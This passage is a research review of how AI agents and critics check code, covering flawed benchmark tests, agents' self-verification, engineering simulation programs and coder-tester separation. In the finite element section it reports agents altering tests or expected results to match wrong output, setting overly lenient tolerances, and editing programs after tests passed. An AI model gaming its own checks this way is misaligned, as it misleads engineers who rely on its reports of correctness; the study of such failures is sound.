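Tests can also reject patches that work. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another one fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. Since OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks alone are 16% of it.

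OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Overly strict tests were one of the main faults, but other tests let incomplete fixes pass.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used critics to look for overly strict tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each issue with its tests, and the pair flagged a task only if both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. On 206 tasks with known answers, the pair flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. The pair then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

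To check those flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 leading submissions, and 61% passed. Some probably passed only because the new tests were weaker. When they forced Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests for tasks that neither critic had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

Combining the audits by Yu and colleagues and by Aggarwal and Hu gives a rough estimate of how well the original tests work. Thirty submissions, each with one patch for each of 500 tasks, make 15,000 patches. The table treats the two groups of leading submissions as the same, takes both sets of revised tests as correct, and counts every other failed patch as wrong.

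| | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 8,857 | 2,184 |
| Failed the original tests | about 1,330 | about 2,630 |

On these assumptions, the tests accept about 87% of correct patches but reject only about 55% of wrong ones. Even if every patch that needed loosened tests was actually wrong, the tests would reject only 64% of wrong patches. About 74% of the patches pass and 68% are correct, so the average leaderboard score is only about six points too high. The gap is small because the correct patches that fail partly offset the wrong ones that pass, but one accepted patch in five is wrong.

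METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. That is far fewer than Aggarwal and Hu's results would suggest. The two findings may not conflict, because METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random and a patch can fix an issue without being good enough to merge.

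### What a round of comments would fix

Neither METR study let the agent respond to its reviewers, so METR says the gap doesn't show a limit on what the models can do. Missing documentation and ignored conventions look easy to fix once pointed out, but a reviewer's comment may not be enough to fix a patch that misunderstands the issue.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 481 human review comments on open-source pull requests into tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the code and the comment but not the test. Its repairs passed the test for 234 comments (49%) within a fixed number of attempts. Some of the rejected repairs may have been correct, because a few tests accepted only one particular implementation. The agent was also revising other people's patches, and no maintainer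 reviewed the results.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from coding agents. In 28 of them, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28 the reviewer changed the code directly. These interventions mostly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automatic checks and project conventions, and seldom with core functionality. Another 288 were merged with no visible feedback or reviewer changes.

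Merged pull requests can't show how often review comments fail to make a patch acceptable, and rejected ones are hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejections and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Others were duplicates or had gone inactive, and a third had no visible explanation. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that reviewer engagement was the factor most strongly correlated with a merge, but reviewers may spend more time on patches they already expect to accept.

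Reviewers miss errors too. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of merged pull requests from agents needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for those written by people.

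## Command-line agents that check their own solutions

An agent usually checks its own patch before submitting it to a maintainer, perhaps by running the program on a sample input or opening the file it has just written. This is called self-verification. The agent acts as its own critic, with the advantage of being able to run the work as well as read it.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well agents using ten models check their own solutions on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The benchmark has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal, such as completing a mathematical proof. After the agent stops, an official evaluator tests the result.

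An agent's final score doesn't show how good its checks were, because the agent may have fixed some errors along the way. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for the earliest point in each run at which the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted. They replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the task and ran the official evaluator on the solution. They then compared the evaluator's result with that of the agent's first round of checks.

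In one run, GLM-5.2 had to prove that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a program that checks proofs. When it compiled its full proof, Coq reported a mismatch on line 13. The evaluator also rejected the proof when it was replayed, so the check had caught a real error. The agent then rewrote the faulty step, compiled the proof again and passed.

Three language models labelled where the first complete solution appeared in each run and what the check found, and a majority vote usually settled the final label. On 20 runs that people had also reviewed, each model's labels matched the human ones 77–87% of the time, so the rates below include some labelling error.

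The official evaluator can be wrong too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in the benchmark's previous version, and in 57% of those the instructions and the tests disagreed. For example, one test required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, but the instructions never mentioned this. Luo and colleagues used the repaired version, but any remaining mismatch between instructions and tests would make a correct solution look like an error that the agent had missed.

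### How often the checks were right

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of runs, although the standard prompt didn't tell them to. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 32% | 12–49% |
| Correct first solutions that passed the agent's check (true positive rate) | 90% | 87–93% |
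| Wrong first solutions in which the check exposed an error (true negative rate) | 61% | 49–72% |
| Solutions that were wrong when the check exposed an error | 93% | 85–99% |
| Solutions that were correct when the check exposed none | 52% | 30–67% |
| Caught errors that the agent repaired | 49% | 24–76% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57% | 27–79% |

A true negative rate of 61% is much better than the 25% or less that Jain and colleagues found for most critics that judged feedback on student code. Still, a solution that passed the agent's own check was barely more likely to be right than wrong.

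An error report is stronger evidence than a clean result. Wrong solutions led to an error report about six times as often as correct ones did (61% against 10%), while correct solutions got a clean result only a little over twice as often as wrong ones (90% against 39%). One reason is that a single failed check can show that a solution is wrong, while a clean result means only that the agent's checks found no problem, and those checks may be based on the agent's own misunderstanding of the task.

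The rest of the gap between 93% and 52% arises because 68% of first solutions were wrong. An error report raised the chance that a solution was wrong from 68% to 93%, and a clean check raised the chance that it was correct from 32% to 52%. If half of the first solutions had been correct and the checker's error rates had stayed the same, error reports would have been right about 86% of the time and clean checks about 70%.

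Stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors. The four with the highest final scores (GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) caught 49–58% of their wrong first solutions, while the other six caught 63–72%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when critics judged strong generators' mathematics. This is probably because strong models get the easier tasks right the first time, so the mistakes they do make are subtler. A solution that passed a stronger model's own check was still more likely to be correct than one that passed a weaker model's, but only because more of the stronger models' first solutions were correct.

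Newer models solve more of these tasks. On October 1, Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard with 87.6%. It ran on the same agent software that Luo and colleagues used, and their best models scored 78.7%. But a higher score doesn't mean that a model's checks are more reliable.

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and eight other models on longer tasks, in which each agent built a software feature in two to ten stages. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agent did not see the results. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test of its own work passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

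The 52.7% is a worse result than Luo and colleagues' 52%, despite the similar figures, because here a clean check added only about two points to the chance of being right. For Claude Opus 5.5 it added almost nothing. Its stages passed the hidden tests 68.6% of the time when the agent's last test passed and 68.1% when it failed. The timing of the check may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues scored the first check, while Wang and colleagues looked at the last one, after the agent had had a chance to fix whatever its tests could reveal. Those tests don't detect most of the errors left by then.

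### What happened to the wrong solutions

At Luo and colleagues' average rates, the first check misses about 39 of every 100 wrong first solutions and exposes an error in the other 61. The agents repair about 30 of those 61.

These numbers are approximate because they come from multiplying averages across models that differ a lot. Giving more weight to the models with more wrong first solutions changes the split to about 37 missed, 36 caught but not repaired, and 27 repaired.

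An agent can still correct some of the 39, because it may find a mistake after its first round of checks. Accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first solution and the last, and repairs of errors that the first check caught account for about 18 of those points. Most of the other seven probably came from errors that the first check missed and the agent fixed later. That would be roughly a quarter of the missed errors on average, and about half for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

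The agent may not have noticed some of the 31, however, because the annotators counted an error as caught if a check's output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent overlooked it.

If the agents had caught all 100 wrong solutions and still repaired 49% of them, they would have fixed 49 instead of 30. If they had repaired everything they caught, they would have fixed 61. The estimate of 49 is probably too high, since errors that are hard to detect may also be hard to repair.

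Luo and colleagues stress repair because a model's repair rate correlated with its final score at 0.98. But in their figures, the correlation between the accuracy of a model's first solutions and its final score is also 0.98. Models with higher final scores did better at both, so the correlation doesn't show how much improving repair alone would raise the score.

In Wang and colleagues' longer tasks, agents had more trouble detecting errors than repairing them. After an agent had failed one stage, it went through the next without noticing the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. Agents noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

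### Why agents fail to repair errors they have found

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs by 2025 models on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. A language model drafted the annotations, and people checked them and decided every label. Mistakes were common even in successful runs, 71% of which had recovered from at least one. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). When these signs appeared, agents acted on at least one in 92% of successful runs, but did so before it was too late in 37% of failed runs.

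Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a run that goes wrong and still succeeds must have dealt with the error somehow. The agents' behavior in the failed runs is more informative. In 24% of failed runs, the agent knew something was wrong but mostly kept trying to fix the wrong cause. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps agents took after their runs could no longer succeed. In another 15% of failed runs, the agent mostly repeated the same unsuccessful approach.

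One agent had to create a shared folder in a system directory. It ran its command with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". `sudo` wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It then created the folder somewhere else, set up the access rules there and confirmed that they were in place. Each step was sensible given the diagnosis, but the folder was still in the wrong location.

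Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a repair. That seems reasonable, although a long repair may simply mean that the problem is hard.

In Buchanan and colleagues' trials, more than half of the failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time, so some agents may have found an error too late to fix it.

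Recognising an error and correcting it are also separate stages when agents use websites and desktop programs. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors that agents made in such tasks. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help. When an agent visibly recognised an error that it later fixed, the recognition usually came about one step after the error. The correction took longer, and its timing varied much more.

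Fixing only some errors achieved little. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18% when they fixed some and 21% when they fixed none. After fixing one error, agents fixed 76% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 48% of errors of other types. Perhaps they had learned a remedy they could reuse, though some types of error may just be easier to fix.

### What the feedback should contain

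If agents often detect errors but can't work out how to fix them, more informative feedback should help. Ray and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* with VeriHarness, a system in which a model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it. Because the program is an automatic metric, the experiment tests repair separately from a critic's judgment.

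The tasks were 50 small text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the program ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, up to four attempts in total.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The simplest feedback was an error message with the rejected command. A fuller version gave the rejected command, "open chest", and its position in the plan. The fullest version also listed up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, including taking the spork from the chest. With that list, the model's next plan won the game.

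| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and observed value | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The fullest feedback in labelled fields raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for Qwen and 42 for Llama, and most of the gain came from the alternatives it included. The models won at most one more game with labelled fields than with prose. Extra attempts didn't make up for poor feedback. On 15 of the games, models given only the error message won no more with eight attempts than with four.

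These were small, old models playing very simple games. When a goal takes two steps, a list of 12 valid commands may nearly give away the answer. Ray and Goyal also didn't test the alternatives without the location, so the two may only work together. In most software work, a checker can't list the valid repairs. A stronger model may not need such a list, since GLM-5.2 fixed its Coq proof from a message that gave only the location and the mismatch.

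Better feedback also can't help when the check finds nothing wrong. Ray and Goyal tested Qwen on 15 short programming tasks, each with one visible test. Its first program for each task passed the visible test, so it never received feedback, but one of the 15 programs failed the hidden tests.

### Training agents to check and repair

Luo and colleagues tried to improve both detection and repair through training. The usual method trains a small model to imitate complete runs by a stronger one, but those runs mostly show how to check the stronger model's solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the small model's. In their method, the small model works until it has a complete solution, then the stronger model takes over to check and repair it. They keep the runs that pass the official evaluator and train the small model only on the part the stronger model wrote.

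With GLM-5.2 as the stronger model, this method raised the scores of three Qwen3.5 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 10 to 17 percentage points, with the largest gain from 46.4% to 63.3%. The scores were also 4 to 9 points higher than with imitation of complete runs. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the training, imitating complete runs lowered scores by 6 to 26 points, while the new method's effect ranged from a 2-point drop to a 4-point gain.

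Of the average improvement of 12.7 points, 5.5 came from more first solutions being correct rather than from better checking and repair, even though the training covered only what happened after the first solution.

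## Finite element programs that pass the agent's own tests

When an agent misunderstands a task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. Engineering simulations are a good example. In finite element analysis, a program predicts how a structure such as a bridge will bend by dividing it into small pieces called elements, writing equations for each piece and solving them together. If the calculation converges, the program has solved its equations, but they may describe a bridge with the wrong stiffness or load, and the plot will still look like a bending bridge.

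*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes this problem in simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. The request was to inject 2 kg per second for four years, then stop and monitor the site for another six. Model-written inputs set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and continued the injection after the four years. An automatic metric compared the increase in stored gas with the amount injected. The two matched because the simulator correctly tracked the gas injected, even though the amount differed from the request. The team solved this by also comparing the inputs and results with the request.

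In another test, the team planted seven errors and switched off the input checks. Five of the errors crashed the simulator or failed the physics checks. In one of the two that got through, the rock layer that should trap the gas had the same permeability as the layer that stores it.

### Writing a program and testing it

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied how well models write and test finite element programs. Each of 15 models made five attempts at each of 17 tasks, such as computing how a thin plate bends or how a solid block vibrates. The models got a detailed specification but couldn't run code in this part of the study. The researchers ran each program on fixed inputs and compared its outputs with those of a reference program the models never saw.

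The same models also wrote tests. A test succeeded only if it passed the reference program and failed every deliberately faulty program assigned to it. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler task, from the benchmark's first version, that shows why such tests are hard to write. The correct program computes a beam's stiffness matrix, a table of numbers that relates forces to movements. The faulty program swaps the beam's resistance to bending in one direction with its resistance in the other. Its matrix describes a valid beam turned on its side, so a test that checks only the matrix's size and symmetry would pass it.

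A test can catch the swap by loading the end of the beam and comparing the deflection with a textbook formula. In the benchmark's test, the beam is 1.5 times as stiff in one direction as in the other, so the faulty program's deflection is a third too small under one of the loads. The same test would not have detected the swap if the beam had been square.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of successful tests (82.6%), and 82.4% of its programs were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna came third at testing with 74.3%, though only 54.1% of its programs were correct. On two versions of the plate-bending task, all ten of Claude Fable 5.1's programs were correct, but none of its tests succeeded.

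A test counts as unsuccessful if it misses an error or fails the correct program, and the score depends on which faulty programs the researchers chose. The 49.9% therefore doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.1's tests miss half of all errors.

### One success in three attempts, or three

Six of the models also ran as agents that could run code, read the results and revise. In SimpleAgent, the simpler of two setups, the agent could only run Python or submit, and was prompted to write and run tests.

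Hamdi and colleagues report the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds and the chance that all three do. They estimate both from the five attempts at each task, which contain ten possible groups of three. If *c* of the five attempts succeed, the estimates are

at least one of three = 1 − C(5 − *c*, 3)/10

all three = C(*c*, 3)/10,

where C(*a*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from *a*. With three successes out of five, every group of three contains at least one success, but only one group contains nothing else. The estimates are therefore 100% and 10%.

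Claude Opus 5, working in SimpleAgent, averaged 96.5% on the first measure and 77.1% on the second across the tasks, and 85.9% of its attempts succeeded. All 12 of its failures were on four of the 17 tasks, so it was unreliable on only a few tasks. If every attempt had instead had the same 85.9% chance of success, all three would have succeeded only about 63% of the time. The 96.5% is useful to an engineer only if something can pick out a correct program from the three, and the agent's own tests often can't.

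### Why wrong programs passed

The two agent setups produced 926 submissions, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. The agents had done some checking on every wrong submission. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in those checks into six categories, and one submission could fall into several.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Wrong submissions | Share of 249 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage of shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
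| Reliance on generic consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% |
| Tests that share the program's error | 71 | 28.5% |
| Changing a test, or its interpretation, to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% |
| Changing the program after testing it | 15 | 6.0% |
| Tests too lenient to detect an error | 11 | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's program for a vibrating solid had poor test coverage. The agent tested it only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes, where the terms that account for slanted shapes are zero, so a mistake in them has no effect. The program failed when the benchmark used a distorted mesh.

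GLM-5.2 relied on generic checks for the same task. It confirmed that the stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the solid responded properly when moved without deforming, and that a scaling factor for the cube was right. It took these as proof that the program was correct, but the program also failed on the distorted mesh. Many wrong programs, including the one with the swapped beam, have these properties. Generic checks and poor coverage often occurred together, and at least one was present in 220 of the 249 cases (88%). Domain experts who reviewed models' simulation work for *SimulCost* (2026) similarly found that some models treated convergence as the only sign of success and ignored physical anomalies.

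The rarer categories are more like carelessness. In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna set an error tolerance larger than the displacement it expected, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Its actual program failed all six benchmark checks. In a task on permanent deformation in metal, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output.

In another run, GPT-5.6 Luna edited its program after the tests had passed. The new version produced a negative value for accumulated deformation, which cannot be negative. Fourteen of the 15 cases of this kind came from SimpleAgent, which required the last piece of code to run without an error but didn't require the agent to submit the version it had tested.

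These shares describe only the wrong submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not classify the checks behind the 677 correct ones, and those checks may have been just as thin. So we can't infer from the 73.1% how many errors better coverage would prevent.

Language models also assigned the categories. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each labelled every case, and GPT-6 Astra made the final decision on the 145 cases (58%) where they disagreed on at least one label. Agreement ranged from 0.55 for lenient tests to 0.88 for changes after testing, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

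GPT-6 Astra could add labels as well as remove them. Tests that share the program's error made up 23.4% of the initial judgments and 28.5% of the final ones. The researchers read more than 20 failed runs to help define the categories, but the shares are best treated as approximate.

### Tests that share the program's error

More testing can fix poor coverage, but it may not help when the tests and the program share an error. One of the simplest tasks in the study was to compute the stress in a metal that hardens. Beyond a certain stress, such a metal deforms permanently, and deforming it further takes more and more force. Kimi K3 misread one of the material's parameters and used that misreading in both its program and its tests' expected results. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

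Hamdi and colleagues don't name the parameter, but it is easy to see how such a mistake could happen, because engineers describe hardening in more than one way. FElupe's *Plasticity with Isotropic Hardening*, an example for a Python library, gives a hardening modulus, which is the rise in yield stress per unit of permanent stretch. COMSOL's *Elastoplastic Analysis of Holed Plate*, an example for a commercial simulation package, gives a tangent modulus. This is the rise in stress per unit of total stretch, which includes the elastic part that springs back when the load is removed. If *E* is the metal's elastic stiffness and *H* is its hardening modulus, then

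tangent modulus = *E* × *H* / (*E* + *H*).

Suppose a bar has an elastic stiffness of 200,000 megapascals (MPa), a yield stress of 250 MPa and a hardening modulus of 20,000 MPa. A machine stretches it by 1%. The bar yields at a strain of 0.125%, which leaves 0.875%. The tangent modulus after yield is 200,000 × 20,000 / 220,000, or about 18,182 MPa, so the stress rises by 159 MPa to 409 MPa.

If the agent reads the 20,000 as the tangent modulus, its program adds 175 MPa instead of 159 and returns 425 MPa. When the agent works out the expected result separately, it makes the same mistake and also gets 425 MPa, so the test passes. The stress still rises smoothly after yielding, and the plot looks normal for a metal. Repeating the test at 2% and 5% would also show perfect agreement.

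The weak point of these tests is the expected result. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports the same problem more generally in model-written tests of model-written code. Even when the models were given inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, their corrected tests caught at most about 30% of faults, and people still had to validate the expected results.

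Showing a model the faulty code makes its tests worse. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models from 2025 write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests treated the bug as correct behaviour and 2.98% caught it. When they saw the repaired code instead, 0.46% treated the bug as correct and 8.51% caught it.

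In practice, nobody has the repaired code, so the team had the model describe what the method was meant to do and then write tests from the description alone. This raised the share of tests that caught the bug to 4.50% and the average number of methods with at least one such test from 45 to 73. Giving the model both the description and the code helped much less. However, the model wrote the description from buggy code, so the description could reproduce the bug.

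### Separating the coder from the tester

Hamdi and colleagues tried a similar separation with two agents. A coder writes the program and can run it up to three times before handing over each version. A tester writes tests from the specification and runs them on a compiled version, so it can see what the program does but not the source code. The tester sends the coder comments and the names of failed tests, and keeps its tests for the next version. Only the tester decides when to submit.

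In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for a rubber-like material that stretches a long way. The program matched the exact solution for a uniform stretch almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, then tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of its 15 tests. Claude corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra next shifted every point on the boundary by the same amount, which should have moved the interior point equally but didn't. This led Claude to find an incorrect derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the benchmark. The shift test is a generic consistency check, and such checks can be very useful when a program fails them.

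| Setup | Correct programs | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, unable to run code | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, unable to run code | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, unable to run code | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 testing its own work in SimpleAgent | 85.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra as coder, Claude Fable 5.1 as tester | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |
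| Claude Fable 5.1 as coder, GPT-6 Astra as tester | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |

The 97.6% and 88.8% results are the best in the study, but they can't be credited to the separation alone. Neither Claude Fable 5.1 nor GPT-6 Astra worked as a single agent that tested its own programs, so the comparison with Claude Opus 5 is between different models. Comparing each pair with its coder working alone isn't much better, because the lone models couldn't run code. Running code and revising by itself raised Claude Opus 5's chance of three successes by 11 points, but didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna or GLM-5.2 on that measure.

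The benefit also depended on which model wrote the code. GPT-6 Astra's correct programs rose from 70 to 79 out of 85 when it could run code and had a tester. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 74 to 75, even though its tester was the model with the best test-writing score.

The testers still approved 16 wrong programs across the two pairings. Fifteen of these were on two tasks in which the coder had to write the formulas for the Specht triangle, an element for modelling thin plates. All the models find these formulas hard, and got them right in only four of 75 attempts in the part of the study without code execution. Yet Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% at writing tests for the formulas, where the tests had to reject errors planted by the researchers. As testers, they missed errors made by a capable coder and approved wrong versions in eight of ten attempts at that task.

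*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tests separation more cleanly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services, such as a room-booking system, along with tests for them. The same model then wrote new tests in a fresh conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the code. The researchers planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, compared with 95.4% for the fresh tests.

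Using a different company's model did not help, as GPT-5.5 also caught 85.1%. However, the comparison included only one model from each company, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester.

The improvement came mostly from better test coverage. The builder had handled some subtle interactions correctly but never tested them, so its tests would not detect a later change that broke them. Every program it wrote was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether a fresh conversation corrects a shared misreading. The same model might well misread the specification the same way twice, just as different critics often make the same mistakes.

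### What an expert could catch at a glance

No person intervened in Hamdi and colleagues' runs, so we can only infer what an expert would have caught. That would depend largely on what the expert looked at. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026), in which experts graded errors in simulations of atoms and molecules, describes "silent" errors that leave no sign in the output, so people can find them only by reading the script. For instance, if a simulation should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds, steps of 10 crash it immediately, but steps of 3 corrupt the results without crashing it. An engineer who only glanced at the plots would probably miss many of the wrong finite element programs too.

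A list of the agent's tests would be more useful. An engineer could quickly see that the agent had tested only a cube, or had checked little beyond symmetry, and could ask in one sentence for a test on a distorted element. That test would probably have exposed the errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's and GLM-5.2's programs. Engineers might also send back many correct programs, since a program can be correct even when its tests are limited. An excessive tolerance should be just as easy to spot if the list shows the expected value next to it.

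When an agent has changed a test to fit its output, the final tests look fine, so the engineer would need to see the earlier version of the test. A program can catch changes made after testing by comparing the submitted file with the tested one, so this check requires no expertise.

Tests that share the program's error are the hardest to catch this way. In the hardening example, the expert would see a sensible set of tests, all passing, and a stress of 425 MPa, which looks as plausible as 409 MPa. To find the mistake, the expert would have to compare the code with the specification or try a case with a known answer.

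It would be quicker for the agent to ask which modulus the specification meant. In Sion and April's study, testers that wrote tests from the specification alone asked at least one question about an unclear point in 91.1% of runs. The researchers deliberately left five points open in one service. The same-model testers that started from the specification raised two of them in most runs, while the builder raised neither. An expert could answer such a question in seconds, but an agent that is confident in its misreading may never ask it.

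## A critic that made automated model search worse

When a critic passes a wrong program, the damage may be limited to that program. But if the critic also suggests what to try next, poor advice can affect all the later work and make the final result worse than with no critic at all.

Automated machine learning is a good place to measure a critic's effect because researchers can repeat the same search with and without one. Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will accept an offer. It has to choose a type of model, such as a set of decision trees, decide how to transform the input data, and pick settings such as the number of trees. Each combination of these choices is a configuration. An automated search trains a model with one configuration and scores it on validation data, which are customer records not used for training. It then tries other configurations until its budget runs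 out, keeping the best one found so far. A critic can read the scores and suggest which configuration to try next.

The validation score, an automatic metric, gives some protection, because the search keeps its existing configuration when a suggested one scores badly. But the bad suggestion still uses up a round.

### Four searches over the same configurations

In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined eight model types, four sets of input transformations and three groups of settings into 96 configurations. They trained and scored all 96 on each dataset in advance. Each search then selected eight configurations and received each one's validation score only after selecting it. Because every search used the same stored scores, they differed only in how they selected configurations.

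One search had no critic and picked configurations at random. Another also picked at random but used different random numbers, which shows how much the result depends on luck. In the search with a real critic, a language model read the scores so far and the list of untried configurations, gave an assessment and named the next one to try. An ideal selector always took the untried configuration with the highest validation score, which no real critic could do because it would need the scores before any training.

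The team judged each search by the AUC (area under the curve) of its final model on separate test data. In the bank example, AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen customer who accepted the offer higher than a randomly chosen customer who declined. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The experiment compares a language model's choices with random ones. It can't isolate the effect of the critique, because the same model call produced both the critique and the choice. A model might assess the scores sensibly and still choose badly.

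### How much the critic lost

With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets, typically by about 0.03 AUC. The largest gap was 0.245, on a dataset of census records called Adult, where random search reached 0.93 and the critic's search only 0.68. Since the search keeps its best result, the model must have gone eight rounds without picking a good configuration.

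The critic also had little room to improve on random search. Even the ideal selector beat it by less than 0.01 on every dataset, because eight random picks usually included a good configuration. In some research loops a critic catches problems that the score misses, but here the score measured almost exactly what the researchers wanted.

The team then tried seven models on up to six of the datasets. The table shows the change in AUC compared with random search.

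| Model | Datasets | Average change | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B | 4 | −0.071 | −0.210 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | −0.071 | −0.245 | +0.006 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 6 | −0.003 | −0.012 | +0.001 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.012 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.008 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | −0.013 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | +0.002 | −0.001 | +0.006 |

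Newer and larger models mostly came close to zero, but size and age don't explain every result. Llama-3.3-70B lost on five of the six datasets, while the much smaller Ministral-3-8B hardly lost anything. Du and colleagues chose these datasets partly because Llama-3.1-8B had done badly on them, so the table can't show how common such losses are. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and none is close to today's best.

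Differences of a few thousandths may just be luck. On the Electricity dataset, random search averaged 0.9411 in one set of runs and 0.9465 in another. Such variation probably explains how Ministral-14B gained 0.012 there, more than the team's main estimate of the possible gain from ideal selection (0.0077).

The loss of 0.245 isn't typical even of Llama-3.1-8B. The model always gave its most likely answer, so the same bad sequence of choices could repeat from run to run. In another set of runs with ten rounds instead of eight, the model lost only 0.0002 on Adult. With 250 configurations and 20 rounds, it came out 0.0003 ahead of random search. It had no clear effect on a credit-scoring task or two text-classification tasks, and it slightly beat random search at choosing forecasting methods and document-retrieval settings.

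Still, the loss on Adult came from the model's poor choices, not from a formatting problem. The system picked a configuration at random when the model failed to name a valid one, but this never happened in 64 rounds on Adult. In a separate experiment, asking the model to reason first reduced the loss on Adult from 0.278 to 0.041. Sampling five answers per round and combining them cost five times as much and left a loss of 0.071.

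### Random mistakes and repeated ones

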